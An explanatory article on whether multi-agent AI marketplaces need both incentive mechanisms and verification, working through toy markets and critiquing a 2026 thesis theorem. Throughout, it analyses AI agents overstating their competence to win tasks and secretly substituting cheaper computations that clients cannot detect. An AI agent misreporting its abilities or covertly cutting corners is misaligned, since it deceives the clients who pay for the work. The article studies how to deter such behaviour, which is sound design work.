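# Whether multi-agent AI systems need both incentive mechanisms and verification

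## What the two safeguards do and what "jointly necessary" means

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI programs, called agents, divide work among themselves. Today most of these agents are built on large language models. In some systems, a fixed plan assigns each agent its tasks. Others work like a marketplace. A client (a person, a firm or another AI agent) posts a task, several agents state a price or a chance of success, and the client picks one, waits for the result and pays.

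Parts of such a marketplace already exist. Agents can advertise their skills through the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, two standards that let one agent call another. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a test market in which 25 agents post tasks, bid on them, do the work, judge it and pay for it. The surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus its computing cost) was 1.58 times as high as when every agent did its own tasks.

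A market like this can lose value in two ways. An agent may overstate its competence or misstate its cost, and so win a task that suited a competitor better. Or the right agent may win and then do the work badly where nobody sees it. Designers address false reports with an incentive mechanism, a set of rules that uses the agents' reports to assign tasks and set payments, chosen so that self-interested agents produce a good outcome. They address unseen bad work with verification, which covers any check of whether a report was true or whether an agent carried out a computation as promised.

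### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists named both problems long before AI agents existed. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) considers a principal who relies on an agent. Under hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, such as its own cost or competence. Under hidden action, the agent does something the principal cannot observe, typically how hard it works. Economists often call hidden information "adverse selection" and hidden action "moral hazard", though Arrow thought these terms, which come from insurance, fit only special cases.

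*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the distinction to language models that delegate to one another. Each model works within a limited context window, so a sub-agent has read material that its supervisor has not. The supervisor also usually sees the sub-agent's answer without the reasoning behind it.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) argue in *MarketBench* that a marketplace operator may lack information about agents, even though only a few companies make leading models and the operator could test them all. They say a model's success on a particular task is hard to predict even when its design is public. They add that an agent includes not only a model but also tools, instructions and data that its owner supplies and the operator may never see.

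In the market that Liu and colleagues built, the hidden action is the winning contractor's private choice of which grade of model will do the work. The contractor pays for the computing, so it profits more from a cheaper grade. Returning the output of a cheaper computation in place of the promised one is called computation substitution.

A client cannot always tell from a bad result which problem caused it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model and returns a fluent but wrong summary. If the agent only ever had the small model, its advertisement was false and the problem is hidden information. If its owner advertised a better model and swapped it out after winning the job, the problem is hidden action.

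### What an incentive mechanism can do with reports

A mechanism is incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting honestly. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the notion in 1972, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design. The strong form of the condition is that u(θ, r) ≥ u(θ′, r) for every θ, θ′ and r, where θ is an agent's true private information, θ′ is any other report it could make, r is the reports of everyone else, and u(θ, r) is the agent's expected profit from reporting θ.

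The simplest example is an auction in which costs are private and every provider is sure to succeed at the task. The client gives the task to the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. A provider's bid then affects whether it wins but not the price it receives. Bidding above cost risks losing a profitable job, and bidding below cost risks winning an unprofitable one. This auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which the client chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss it imposes on the others.

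Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) point out in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* that the standard VCG mechanism assumes agents always complete their tasks. It would therefore choose a data centre that charges £5 and succeeds one time in ten over one that charges £10 and never fails.

Asking providers for their success probabilities as well does not fix this by itself. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) consider the case where costs are zero and only the probabilities are private. The usual payment to the winner would be the task's value times the gap between the winner's declared probability and the runner-up's. That payment grows with the winner's own claim, so every provider declares a probability of one. Porter and colleagues conclude that the payment has to depend on whether the task succeeded.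 A client who wants honest reports about competence may therefore already need to observe something after the work is done, so the two safeguards may not be fully separate.

### Checking a report, a computation or an outcome

"Verification" can refer to three different activities, and much of the disagreement over whether a market needs both safeguards arises because writers mean different ones.

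A client can check a report before hiring anyone. Mittal proposes challenges, which are tasks whose answers the client already knows, and attestations, which are signed test results from an independent party. These checks can work without being perfect. If an agent gains g by overclaiming and has to spend c to keep up the pretence through tests and later dealings, overclaiming is unprofitable once c exceeds g. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a simulation study of AI labour markets, states that free and perfect verification would in theory resolve adverse selection altogether. The client would not need to elicit honest reports because it could check the truth directly. But a passed test is no evidence about which model will run later, and Mittal stresses that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged advertisement.

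Checking the computation closes that gap. The client might re-run a sample of jobs on the promised model and compare the outputs, or demand a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced a particular output. Audits and fines make the sampling method effective. Even a perfect check establishes only that the promised model ran. The answer can still be wrong, and another provider's model might have been a better choice.

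The remaining option is to check the outcome, in this case whether the repaired software passes its tests. The client pays for success and ignores how the agent worked. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) study a client who must choose an agent based on what agents report and get it to exert effort, paying only on success. They show that an agent's incentives depend on a single number, its cost of effort divided by its probability of success. An agent with a cost of 3 and a success probability of 0.6 must be paid at least 5 on success for effort to be worthwhile. If the probability is 0.9 and the cost is the same, about 3.33 is enough. Their condition for honest reporting also covers an agent that lies and then decides whether to work.

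As Arrow noted, outcomes are noisy evidence about effort. If the action fully determined the outcome, the principal could infer the action from it. Outcomes can also be hard to judge. Ramchurn and colleagues observe that a client and a provider may disagree about whether a job succeeded. In Liu and colleagues' test market, clients recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16 for work that scored above 0 and below 0.5 out of 1. Clients also underpaid 14% of objectively adequate work.

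### A market with two providers

Suppose a client values a correctly done job at 10 and a failed one at 0. Provider A succeeds with probability 0.9 and provider B with probability 0.6. Either provider can secretly use a cheaper computation, which saves it 1 but lowers its probability of success by 0.2. Proper work costs both providers the same, so we can leave that cost out.

Welfare loss is the value of the best achievable outcome minus the expected value of the outcome reached. The best outcome here is for A to do the job properly, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

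| Safeguards | What happens | Expected value to the client | Loss | Loss if the provider's saving counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | B overclaims, wins and cuts corners | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Honest bidding only | A wins and cuts corners | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Verified execution only | B overclaims, wins and works properly | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | A wins and works properly | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Honest bidding gives A the job, but A still has no reason to spend the extra 1. Verified execution makes the winner run what it promised, but B still wins the job.

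The last column matters because when A cuts corners, the client loses 2 but A keeps 1, and a measure of welfare that includes providers should count both. Porter and colleagues subtract the agents' costs in their definition of welfare. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a theorem on a marketplace of AI agents, adds up only the value of tasks multiplied by competence, which leaves out the provider's saving. Counting that saving can change whether cutting corners is efficient. For a job worth 4 instead of 10, cutting corners destroys 0.8 of expected value and saves 1, so it is efficient, and a client who enforces proper work lowers total welfare by 0.2.

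The row for honest bidding also contains a stipulation. It assumes that the client somehow gets truthful statements of competence while learning nothing about how the work went. If pay depended on reports alone, A and B would have exactly the same reasons to claim a high number, because competence would not enter their profits. The payment rule of Porter and colleagues avoids this by using the outcome. Applied to the example, it gives A 4 if the job succeeds and charges A 6 if it fails:

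- If A works properly, it expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3. If it cuts corners, it expects 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 + 1 = 2.
- If B overclaims and wins, it receives 1 on success and pays 9 on failure. Working properly, it expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, and cutting corners makes that −4.

So under one payment rule, B bids honestly, and A wins and does the work properly, without anyone inspecting the computation. Porter and colleagues note that their results extend to deliberate failures of this sort. The market arguably still involves some verification, though, since the client has to recognise success reliably. A also has to be able to pay 6 in the one case in ten where it fails despite working properly.

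### Three claims that "jointly necessary" can be mistaken for

Two safeguards are jointly necessary when removing either one causes a loss that the other cannot prevent. In the example, removing verified execution causes a loss of 2 (or 1, counting the saving), even if the providers bid honestly. Removing honest bidding causes a loss of 3, and checking the computation more closely does not reduce it. Both safeguards are necessary here only if "verification" means checking the computation, because a client who could also test competence freely and perfectly would reach 9 with verification alone.

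In its weakest sense, "jointly necessary" means that *some* market suffers a loss when a safeguard is missing. One example is enough to prove this, and the two-provider market is one. A worst-case theorem is the same type of claim, with a formula for the size of the worst-case loss.

The claim that *every* market suffers such a loss is much stronger, and small changes to the example refute it. If B is as competent as A, overclaiming does no harm. If the cheap computation saves nothing, nobody has a reason to use it. Even the loss of 3 under verified execution assumes that B wins. If both providers claim certain success and the client tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected loss is 1.5. Guo similarly concedes that in real deployments, reputation and spot checks reduce how often agents substitute computations, and that the loss shrinks in proportion.

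Such results usually use order notation. A loss is O(m) if it is at most some fixed multiple of m once m is large, and Ω(m) if it is at least some fixed positive multiple of m. With honest bidding and no verification, a market of m copies of the example produces a loss of 2m to its clients, which is both O(m) and Ω(m).

Showing that both safeguards are needed does not show that together they are enough, though people also make that inference. Guo explicitly disclaims it, and the theorem's bound for the two safeguards together assumes the random oracle model, which idealises a hash function as a truly random function. The example reaches a loss of zero because only two things can go wrong in it, and each has a perfect remedy. Suppose instead that A believes its success probability is 0.55. A reports that figure honestly, B wins by honestly reporting 0.6 and runs the computation it promised,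 and the client is back at 6.

Mistakes like A's are common among language models. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models, released by early 2026, to forecast their own success rates on 93 software repairs. The prompt offered no reward for a high forecast. The average forecasts ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%, while the actual success rates ranged from 75.3% to 80.6%. GPT-5.2 forecast 63.2% and achieved 80.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast 75.8% and achieved 77.4%, so a client who trusted their forecasts would have hired the slightly weaker model. The forecasts improved when Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a record of its results on other tasks. In simulated auctions, however, the models with this record still earned an average of $0.23 less per task than they would have with perfect self-knowledge, compared with $0.24 less without it.

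## A 2026 theorem on a marketplace of AI agents

The two-provider market loses value when either safeguard is missing, but it is a single example with convenient numbers. Guo tries to prove the same for a market of any size and gives a formula for each loss. The theorem is part of a doctoral thesis submitted to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, a collection of sixteen results about the limits of AI systems with a design rule based on each. The rule from this theorem is to use an incentive mechanism and cryptographic verification together.

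### The market and its three bounds

The market has n agents and m tasks and runs for a single round. Task j is worth Vⱼ to its client, an amount between V_min and V_max, and comes with a required computation, such as running a particular neural network. Agent i has a cost c(i, j) for that computation and a competence q(i, j) between 0 and 1. A mechanism assigns every task to an agent and sets the payments. Guo defines welfare as

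W = Σⱼ Vⱼ · q(f(j), j),

where f(j) is the agent that receives task j. The benchmark for the welfare loss is the assignment with the highest W.

An agent in this market can substitute a cheaper computation, which lowers its competence on task j by Δⱼ. A client can detect this only with verification, which succeeds with probability 1 − e^−κ, where κ is a security setting of the proof system, typically 128. An agent can also misreport its competence to win easy tasks instead of valuable ones. The probability of misreporting is ε, which Guo sets to 0.16 for GPT-4 based on how often the model misplayed short strategic games.

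The thesis illustrates this with a compliance assistant at a financial institution. One language model, prompted differently for each role, plays three agents that bid to settle regulatory questions: the institution, its regulators and its auditors. In this example, computation substitution means giving an approximate ruling that takes less computation than the proper one the client paid for, and misreporting means overbidding on the easy questions.

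The theorem has one bound for each combination of safeguards:

| Safeguards in place | Bound on the expected welfare loss |
|---|---|
| Incentive mechanism only | at least of order mΔ |
| Verification only | at least of order nεV_max |
| Both | at most of order (ε + e^−κ)V_max |

Δ is the smallest of the Δⱼ. The losses with only one safeguard grow with the size of the market, while the loss with both does not appear to depend on n or m. Guo therefore describes the combination as "exponentially better than either component alone".

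### Honest bids followed by substitution

The proof of the bound for a mechanism without verification is short. Guo takes any incentive-compatible mechanism and looks at what the agents do after it has assigned the tasks:

1. The mechanism gives each agent a reason to bid honestly, but it puts no constraint on how the agent then carries out the task.
2. The cheaper computation saves the agent some amount δ, and the client cannot detect it. Every agent therefore does best by substituting on every task.
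3. Each task now yields Vⱼ(q − Δⱼ) where it would have yielded Vⱼq.
4. The best assignment is worth at least as much as the one the mechanism chose, so the total loss is at least ΣVⱼΔⱼ. That sum is at least m · V_min · Δ.

The Ω(mΔ) bound in the theorem treats V_min as a constant above zero. The loss equals ΣVⱼΔⱼ exactly when the mechanism finds the best assignment and every agent substitutes.

The algebra is correct, but the second step is questionable, because a client who cannot detect substitution may still be able to recognise a failed job. For example, a client can refuse to pay for a wrong summary without knowing why it is wrong. If an agent receives s more when the task succeeds than when it fails, substitution reduces its expected pay by sΔⱼ, so it profits from substituting only if δ is larger than sΔⱼ.

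In the two-provider market, cutting corners saves a provider 1 and lowers the probability of success by 0.2, so it is unprofitable whenever the gap in pay between success and failure is above 5. Porter and colleagues' payment rule creates a gap of 10. That rule is incentive compatible, so it is a counterexample to a bound stated for every incentive-compatible mechanism.

More generally, a pay gap equal to the task's value is always enough to stop substitution that wastes value. An agent whose pay falls by Vⱼ on failure loses VⱼΔⱼ by substituting, the same amount the client would have lost, so it substitutes only if it saves more than that. As before, the agent must be able to afford its unlucky failures.

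The bound holds if payments depend only on reports. But as the two-provider market showed, such mechanisms can get agents to report their private costs honestly much more easily than their competence. So the bound fits best in a market where costs are private, the client already knows how competent each agent is, and nobody can judge the finished work.

The proof is also in tension with the mechanism that Guo recommends, which offers agents tasks one at a time at a posted price. In the thesis, an agent's gain from accepting a task is Vⱼq(i, j) minus the price, so the agent would bear the whole loss from its own substitution. It would have no reason to substitute unless δ exceeded VⱼΔⱼ, which contradicts the second step of the proof.

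### Costs that the welfare measure leaves out

W does not subtract the agents' costs c(i, j), so the assignment that maximises it can differ from the best one. For a task worth 10, an agent with competence 0.9 and cost 8 contributes 9 to W, while an agent with competence 0.85 and cost 1 contributes 8.5. Maximising W selects the first agent, although the surplus after costs is 1 with the first and 7.5 with the second.

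When agents substitute, the loss minus what they save is Σ(Vⱼ Δⱼ − δⱼ), where δⱼ is the saving on task j. This can be negative, as with the job worth 4 in the two-provider market, so a theorem about net welfare would also have to assume that substitution is wasteful.

W also leaves out the cost of the proofs. Guo estimates that a verified task costs about 128 times as much as an unverified one. If substitution lowers competence by one percentage point, verification adds 0.01Vⱼ to the task's expected value. That covers the cost of the proof only if the task is worth at least roughly 12,800 times its computing cost. A task that costs one cent to compute would have to be worth about $128, and many tasks would fall on each side of that threshold.

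### When only some agents substitute

Guo calls the bound a worst case and refines it for more ordinary markets. If an agent substitutes on a fraction ρ of assignments, the loss is Ω(ρmΔ). According to the thesis, a market needs some form of verification as long as ρ is at least 1/m, or one substitution in the whole market.

That threshold seems too low to support the conclusion. At ρ = 1/m, the bound shrinks to order Δ and no longer grows with the market. With 100 tasks and a one-point drop in competence, a single substitution loses one hundredth of one task's value. A client could reasonably accept that loss.

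The refinement also treats ρ as a given, although agents decide whether to substitute by comparing what they save with what they risk. If the mechanism bases pay on results and the gap in pay is large enough, ρ falls to zero. The value of verification therefore depends on the mechanism, which the bound doesn't show because it holds ρ at one. Guo does ask readers who cite the theorem in policy debates to describe the loss that verification prevents as a worst case, not as one that every unverified market suffers.

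### Verified work and false bids

Guo proves the bound for verification without a mechanism in two steps. The first shows that the loss is at most nεV_max. Each agent's misreport leads to a bad reassignment with probability at most ε, and a bad reassignment causes a loss of at most V_max. Summing over n agents gives the limit.

To prove a loss of at least that order, Guo constructs a market in which it occurs. The tasks fall into n separate groups, one for each agent, and each group contains a task worth V_max. That task has two candidates, whose competence differs by a fixed amount, say 0.3. Each agent misreports with probability at least ε, independently of the others, and each misreport sends the task to the weaker candidate. The expected loss is then at least 0.3nεV_max, which is Ω(nεV_max).

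This shows that some market loses that much, which is enough for a worst-case theorem. But the construction needs at least n tasks, a condition the theorem does not state. The theorem needs this condition because the formula can otherwise give a loss larger than the total value of the tasks. With 1,000 agents, 10 tasks and ε = 0.16, nεV_max is 160V_max, but the tasks are worth at most 10V_max in total.

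A more serious problem is that ε changes meaning between the definition and the proof. Guo defines ε as an upper limit on the probability that an agent fails to play its own best response, so it is a measure of mistakes. In the proof, ε is a lower limit on the probability that an agent departs from what would be best for everyone.

An agent can misreport even when its rate of mistakes, ε, is zero. In the two-provider market, provider B overclaims because it profits from doing so, not by mistake. The bound nεV_max therefore gives a loss of zero, but the market loses 3 out of a possible 9. The bound should use the rate at which agents misreport when no rule discourages them. That rate is different from ε and needs its own symbol, ε₀.

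The thesis also does not specify how a market without a mechanism assigns tasks, and the loss depends on this. In the two-provider market, a coin toss between identical claims halved the loss. Guo refers to an equilibrium allocation without describing the game that produces it.

Even perfect verification needs a payment rule. If a client checks every computation but pays regardless of the result, the agent still saves by substituting cheaper computations and will keep doing so, even though the client can detect it. In Guo's procedure for checking a sample of tasks, the mechanism penalises an agent that fails. "Verification only" therefore has to mean a market that withholds pay after a failed check but does nothing to discourage false bids.

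### Why the combined bound does not grow with the market

For the case with both safeguards, Guo combines cryptographic proofs with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, one in which the worst result of honesty at each decision is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Two errors remain possible. At least one agent may misreport anyway, which has a probability of at most nε. At least one substitution may slip past the proof system, which has a probability of at most m·e^−κ. Guo uses the random oracle model to treat these errors as independent, assumes that an error costs at most V_max, and arrives at

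expected loss ≤ V_max(nε + m·e^−κ).

The next line of the proof replaces this with O((ε + e^−κ)V_max), which omits n and m. Dropping them is valid in order notation only if they are fixed constants, in which case the losses with a single safeguard do not grow either. The claim that the combination avoids this growth depends entirely on treating n and m as constants in one bound and as variables in the other two.

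With n and m restored, the mechanism's share of the loss is up to nεV_max, and the loss without a mechanism is Ω(nεV_max). These bounds are of the same order, so the theorem as written does not show that the mechanism helps.

For the compliance assistant's three stakeholder groups, Guo gives a loss of order 3εV_max without a mechanism and a bound of order 0.16V_max with both safeguards. Since ε is 0.16, the first figure is 0.48V_max. The threefold improvement comes only from the number of groups, which appears only in the first formula.

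The argument works again if agents misreport more often without a mechanism than with one, so that ε₀ is larger than ε. Incentive mechanisms are designed to create this difference, and they probably do in most markets. But the thesis does not estimate ε₀, and experiments with language models suggest that the difference varies considerably.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models misreported their preferences heavily when the rules rewarded it. One such rule was the Boston mechanism, which assigns pupils to schools by filling first choices first, so a pupil can lose out by honestly listing a popular school. Strategy-proof rules, under which no agent can gain by misreporting, were even more effective with the models than with people. But in a comparison between one strategy-proof rule and one that was not, which rule drew more honest reports depended on the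 model.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that in an auction where honest bidding is always best, one model bid honestly every time, while a small Llama model almost never bid its exact value. The outcome could look equally efficient in both cases. So the gap between ε₀ and ε depends on which models the agents run. Counting false reports can also overstate the loss, because a false report does not always send the task to the wrong agent.

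### How much one error can cost

Guo's argument for capping the loss from an error at V_max holds only for a single task. In the appendix, Guo says that the total value of the tasks limits the loss, but the total value of m tasks can be as high as mV_max.

Part of this is easy to repair by assuming that each misreport and each undetected substitution spoils at most one task. The expected number of spoiled tasks is then at most nε + m·e^−κ, and multiplying by V_max gives the same expression as before. This sum can exceed one, since nε alone is 1.6 with ten agents and ε = 0.16, but that no longer matters because it now bounds an expected number of failures rather than a probability.

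The repair fails if one false report can spoil many tasks. Suppose two providers compete for 100 tasks, each worth V_max. Provider A has competence 0.9 on every task, and provider B has 0.6. With probability 0.16, B overclaims on every task and wins them all. The expected loss is 0.16 × 100 × 0.3V_max = 4.8V_max. The thesis's figure for both safeguards is 0.16V_max, and even with n restored it is only 0.32V_max. Verification does not prevent this loss, because B runs every computation it promised.

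Whether this can happen depends on what ε measures, which the definition does not specify. If it is the probability of a mistake at each decision, an agent that faces 100 offers will make about 16 mistakes, and the loss grows with the number of tasks. If it is the probability that an agent misreports at all, the loss depends on how many tasks the false report affects.

### The calibration

The thesis gives two very different figures for the loss with both safeguards. In the calibration section, Guo sets ε = 0.16 and κ = 128 and gets a loss of about 0.16V_max, nearly all of it from misreporting. The caption of the figure illustrating the theorem puts the loss below 10⁻³⁶V_max, and the chapter's opening and summary repeat that number. The caption also states that the mechanism term dominates, which is inconsistent with a total that small.

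The tiny figure appears to include only the verification term. The thesis writes the chance of a successful forgery as e^−κ but evaluates it as 2^−κ, the usual convention in cryptography. For κ = 128, this is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ per task, or 3 × 10⁻³⁷ over 100 tasks. The figure leaves out the misreporting term, which is more than 35 orders of magnitude larger.

The caption's figures for a single safeguard do not work out either. For GPT-4, 100 tasks and a 1% approximation gap, it gives a loss of about 10% of V_max without verification and the same without a mechanism. If each task is worth V_max, then mΔ is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the loss without verification is V_max, which is ten times the stated amount and 1% of the tasks' total value. The caption does not give the number of agents for the loss without a mechanism, but nεV_max, taken at face value, is already 0.16V_max with one agent, so no number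 of agents produces 10%.

By the figures in the text, adding verification to a mechanism reduces the loss from at least V_max to at most 0.16V_max. That is a sixfold improvement, compared with the at least 34 orders of magnitude stated in the caption. The sixfold figure also omits the factor of n, the number of agents. With ten agents, the bound for both safeguards is 1.6V_max, which is higher than the minimum loss of V_max without verification. In that case the two bounds do not establish any improvement, even though verification does remove the loss from substitution.

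The formula for checking only some of the tasks has the same fault. If the client checks a fraction α of them, Guo bounds the loss by (ε + (1 − α)Δ + α·e^−κ)V_max. Setting α to zero should describe the market without verification. For a gap of 1%, the formula then gives a loss of at most 0.17V_max, but by the theorem, the loss in that market is at least V_max. An upper bound cannot be below a lower bound, so one of the two bounds is missing a factor. Most likely, the formula describes the loss on a single task, while mΔ adds up the loss on all of them.

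If all the figures are per task, the comparison is rather different from the one the thesis presents. Substitution costs 0.01V_max per task, while the misreporting that remains even with the mechanism in place could cost up to 0.16V_max. A client would probably do better to spend the next dollar on a better mechanism, or on agents that respond to it more reliably, than on proofs.

### The author's limits and the theorem's reception

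Guo acknowledges several restrictions. The theorem covers a single round, so it does not account for reputation, sequential auctions or changing preferences. It assumes that welfare is quasilinear, meaning that money changes an agent's payoff at a constant rate. A welfare measure that gave weight to fairness or risk would need its own analysis. The theorem is also a claim about necessity only.

The thesis also lists open questions about the theorem. One is whether reputation could replace cryptographic verification in a repeated market, or would only lower ρ. Another is whether the combined bound would keep its form if welfare depended on how the gains were shared.

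The design rule Guo draws from the theorem is much broader than these limits justify. Under the rule, multi-agent deployments in general should have both safeguards, and the verification should be cryptographic. The proof gives no reason to prefer cryptography, because any method that stops agents from substituting would remove the same loss.

Guo's web page describes peer-reviewed papers on other subjects, and it lists strategy-proof coordination of language-model agents among projects still in development. A brief search in October 2026 found no peer-reviewed version of the theorem and no published reply to it.

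### A version that holds

A narrower claim does hold, and one example market is enough to show it. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each worth 1. On ten of them, a strong candidate competes with a weak one whose competence is 0.3 lower. The weak candidate is a different agent each time, and a false report wins it only that task. On the other 90 tasks, all agents are equally good. Substitution lowers competence by 0.01, clients cannot judge results, and an agent that fails a check receives no pay. Without a mechanism, weak candidates always overclaim (ε₀ = 1), and with one they still overclaim with probability 0.16.

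| Safeguards | Loss from misreports | Loss from substitution | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mechanism only | 0.48 | 1 | 1.48 |
| Verification only | 3 | almost 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0.48 | almost 0 | 0.48 |

Both safeguards are necessary here. Removing verification adds a loss of 1, and removing the mechanism adds 2.52. The exponential improvement applies only to the substitution column, where a proof system replaces a certain loss with a negligible one. The loss from misreports falls only in proportion to ε/ε₀.

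The result depends on two of the assumptions. If weak candidates overclaim with probability 0.16 whether or not there is a mechanism, the mechanism does not reduce the loss, and verification alone brings it down to 0.48. If clients can recognise failure and the mechanism penalises agents for it, no agent substitutes wastefully, and the mechanism alone brings the loss down to 0.48 without any proofs.

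## Mechanisms for agents that reason imperfectly

In the corrected version of the marketplace theorem, the incentive mechanism reduces the probability of a false report from 1 to 0.16. That reduction assumes that agents respond to incentives. Economists usually assume that a bidder knows what it wants and works out which report serves it best. A language model may get that reasoning wrong, and the preferences it appears to have may depend on its prompt. Either problem could stop a mechanism from reducing false reports, however carefully clients verify the work.

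### A model of the imperfect bidder

Guo models a language-model agent as (k, ε)-rational. The lookahead k is how many steps ahead the agent can plan. The error rate ε, which the marketplace theorem also uses, measures only how often the agent fails to pick the best response among strategies within that range. Beyond k steps, the agent may do anything. Guo also gives each prompt its own distribution of valuations, so the same language model can rank two outcomes differently under two prompts.

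Guo estimated ε using a two-step lookahead on 500 games from GTBench, a 2024 suite of board, card and auction games for testing strategic reasoning. The estimate is the sum of ε₁, the rate of reasoning errors, and ε₂, the rate at which changing the prompt reverses the agent's preference.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors (ε₁) | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
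| Preference reversals (ε₂) | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Total (ε) | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| 95% interval for ε | 0.131–0.184 | 0.103–0.152 | 0.178–0.238 | 0.191–0.251 |

These figures come from older models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the other three in 2024, and Guo warns that the values will change with new versions. The thesis treats 0.16 as an upper limit, but even for GPT-4 that figure is a rounded point estimate, and the interval extends to 0.184.

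It is also unclear whether these figures apply to markets, since a model that plays card games badly could still bid truthfully. Newer experiments measure bids directly and have produced quite different numbers.

### Does VCG fail when preferences depend on the prompt?

Guo claims that prompts cause a deeper problem than occasional mistakes. According to a theorem in the thesis, the VCG mechanism fails when agents' preferences depend on their prompts. Under any payment rule, some assignment of prompts makes honest reporting a bad choice for at least one agent.

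In the proof, Guo considers an agent that prefers outcome a to outcome a′ under its actual prompt, but would prefer a′ under another prompt. The mechanism chooses a if the agent reports honestly and a′ if it reports as though it had the other prompt. Guo then picks valuations for the other agents that make the lie profitable.

The lie is profitable only because the payment formula has the wrong sign. Let S(x) be the total value of outcome x to everyone else, and let S₀ be the total value they would get if the agent were absent. The standard payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke, charges the agent S₀ − S(x), which is the harm it does to the others. The formula in the thesis charges S(x) − S₀, so it pays the agent for doing harm.

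An auction with two bidders shows the difference. The first bidder values the item at 10 and the second at 8. If the first bidder wins, it deprives the second of 8, so it should pay 8. Under the thesis's formula it pays −8, so it receives the item plus 8. The second bidder would then want to bid 11, because winning would get it an item worth 8 plus a payment of 10. The rule therefore gives bidders a reason to misreport their values even if their preferences never change.

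With the correct sign, the argument goes the other way. Let v be the agent's valuation under its actual prompt:

- If it reports honestly, it gets v(a) + S(a) − S₀.
- If it lies, it gets v(a′) + S(a′) − S₀.
- Its gain from lying is therefore [v(a′) + S(a′)] − [v(a) + S(a)].

Each bracket is the total value of an outcome to everyone, including the agent. When reports are honest, the mechanism chooses a because a has the highest total, so the gain cannot be positive. This holds whichever prompt produced v. The theorem was supposed to cover every payment rule, so the Clarke payment is a counterexample.

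### The difficulty that prompts do create

The proof fixes the agent's prompt before comparing honesty with lying, so the agent has only one valuation in the proof. But VCG has problems if the valuation changes between the report and the outcome.

Suppose an agent that buys data for a company values a dataset at 90 when its prompt stresses quality and at 40 when its prompt stresses saving money. Under the quality prompt, it honestly bids 90, beats a competitor that bid 70, and pays 70. Before the data arrives, the company switches to the prompt that stresses saving money. The agent has paid 70 for a dataset it values at 40, and the dataset should have gone to the competitor.

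VCG can still work if the agent anticipates the change. If the two prompts are equally likely to apply on delivery, the agent should bid its average value of 65. It then loses to the competitor, which is the right result on average. But if the agent doesn't foresee the change, a better payment rule for reports cannot help, because the report was honest when the agent made it. Somebody has to decide which prompt counts and keep it fixed until the deal is complete, and the other participants may want to check that this happened.

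It also matters whose preferences a prompt expresses. In the thesis's compliance assistant, the institution, its regulators and its auditors all bid through the same language model. Guo treats this as one agent with inconsistent preferences. It seems more natural to treat it as three parties using the same software, and VCG can handle three bidders with different valuations. The more serious danger is that the institution might write the prompt for the regulators' bidder, because no auction rule protects a participant whose opponent controls its bids.

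Guo concedes that a bad assignment of prompts may be unlikely in practice, since the theorem proves only that one exists.

Prompts can also affect bids when the item's value stays the same. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave four language models fixed values between $0 and $49 and had them bid in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is always best. The models' bids differed from their values by $3.20 on average. A prompt telling them to be averse to risk increased the average error to $4.71, although risk aversion is no reason to bid less in a second-price auction. Asking them to think about their opponents also made their bids worse. Since the values were fixed, the mistakes these prompts caused count as reasoning errors.

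### Making honesty obvious

Guo proposes an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanism to remedy the supposed failure of VCG. The economist Shengwu Li introduced the concept for people who struggle to reason about hypothetical cases. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares honesty with a lie while holding the others' actions fixed. OSP requires the worst result of honesty to be at least as good as the best result of deviating, even if the others act differently in the two cases. The agent can then recognise that honesty is safe without working through what the others might do.

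A sealed second-price auction is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof (OSP). A bidder that values the item at 40 may gain nothing by bidding honestly. If it bids 60 and everyone else bids zero, it gets the item for free and gains 40. So the best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, even though lying never does better than honesty against the same opposing bids.

An ascending clock auction removes that comparison. The price rises in steps, and each bidder decides at each step whether to stay or leave. At a price of 30, a bidder with a value of 40 can stay and still leave later without a loss, while leaving guarantees a profit of zero. Above 40, leaving still gives zero, and a bidder who stays can win the item only at a loss. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the sealed auction, apart from rounding to the price steps.

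OSP is a stronger requirement than strategy-proofness. Every OSP mechanism is also strategy-proof, as Ferraioli and Ventre (2017) point out in *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations*. OSP helps agents that fail to see that honesty is their best strategy, but it cannot make honesty the best strategy where no strategy-proof mechanism can. If changing preferences really did make lying profitable under every payment rule that selects the best outcome, no OSP mechanism could select that outcome either.

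Guo's second theorem bounds how often agents depart from honesty in an OSP mechanism:

ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₂ ≤ Tσ²/δ².

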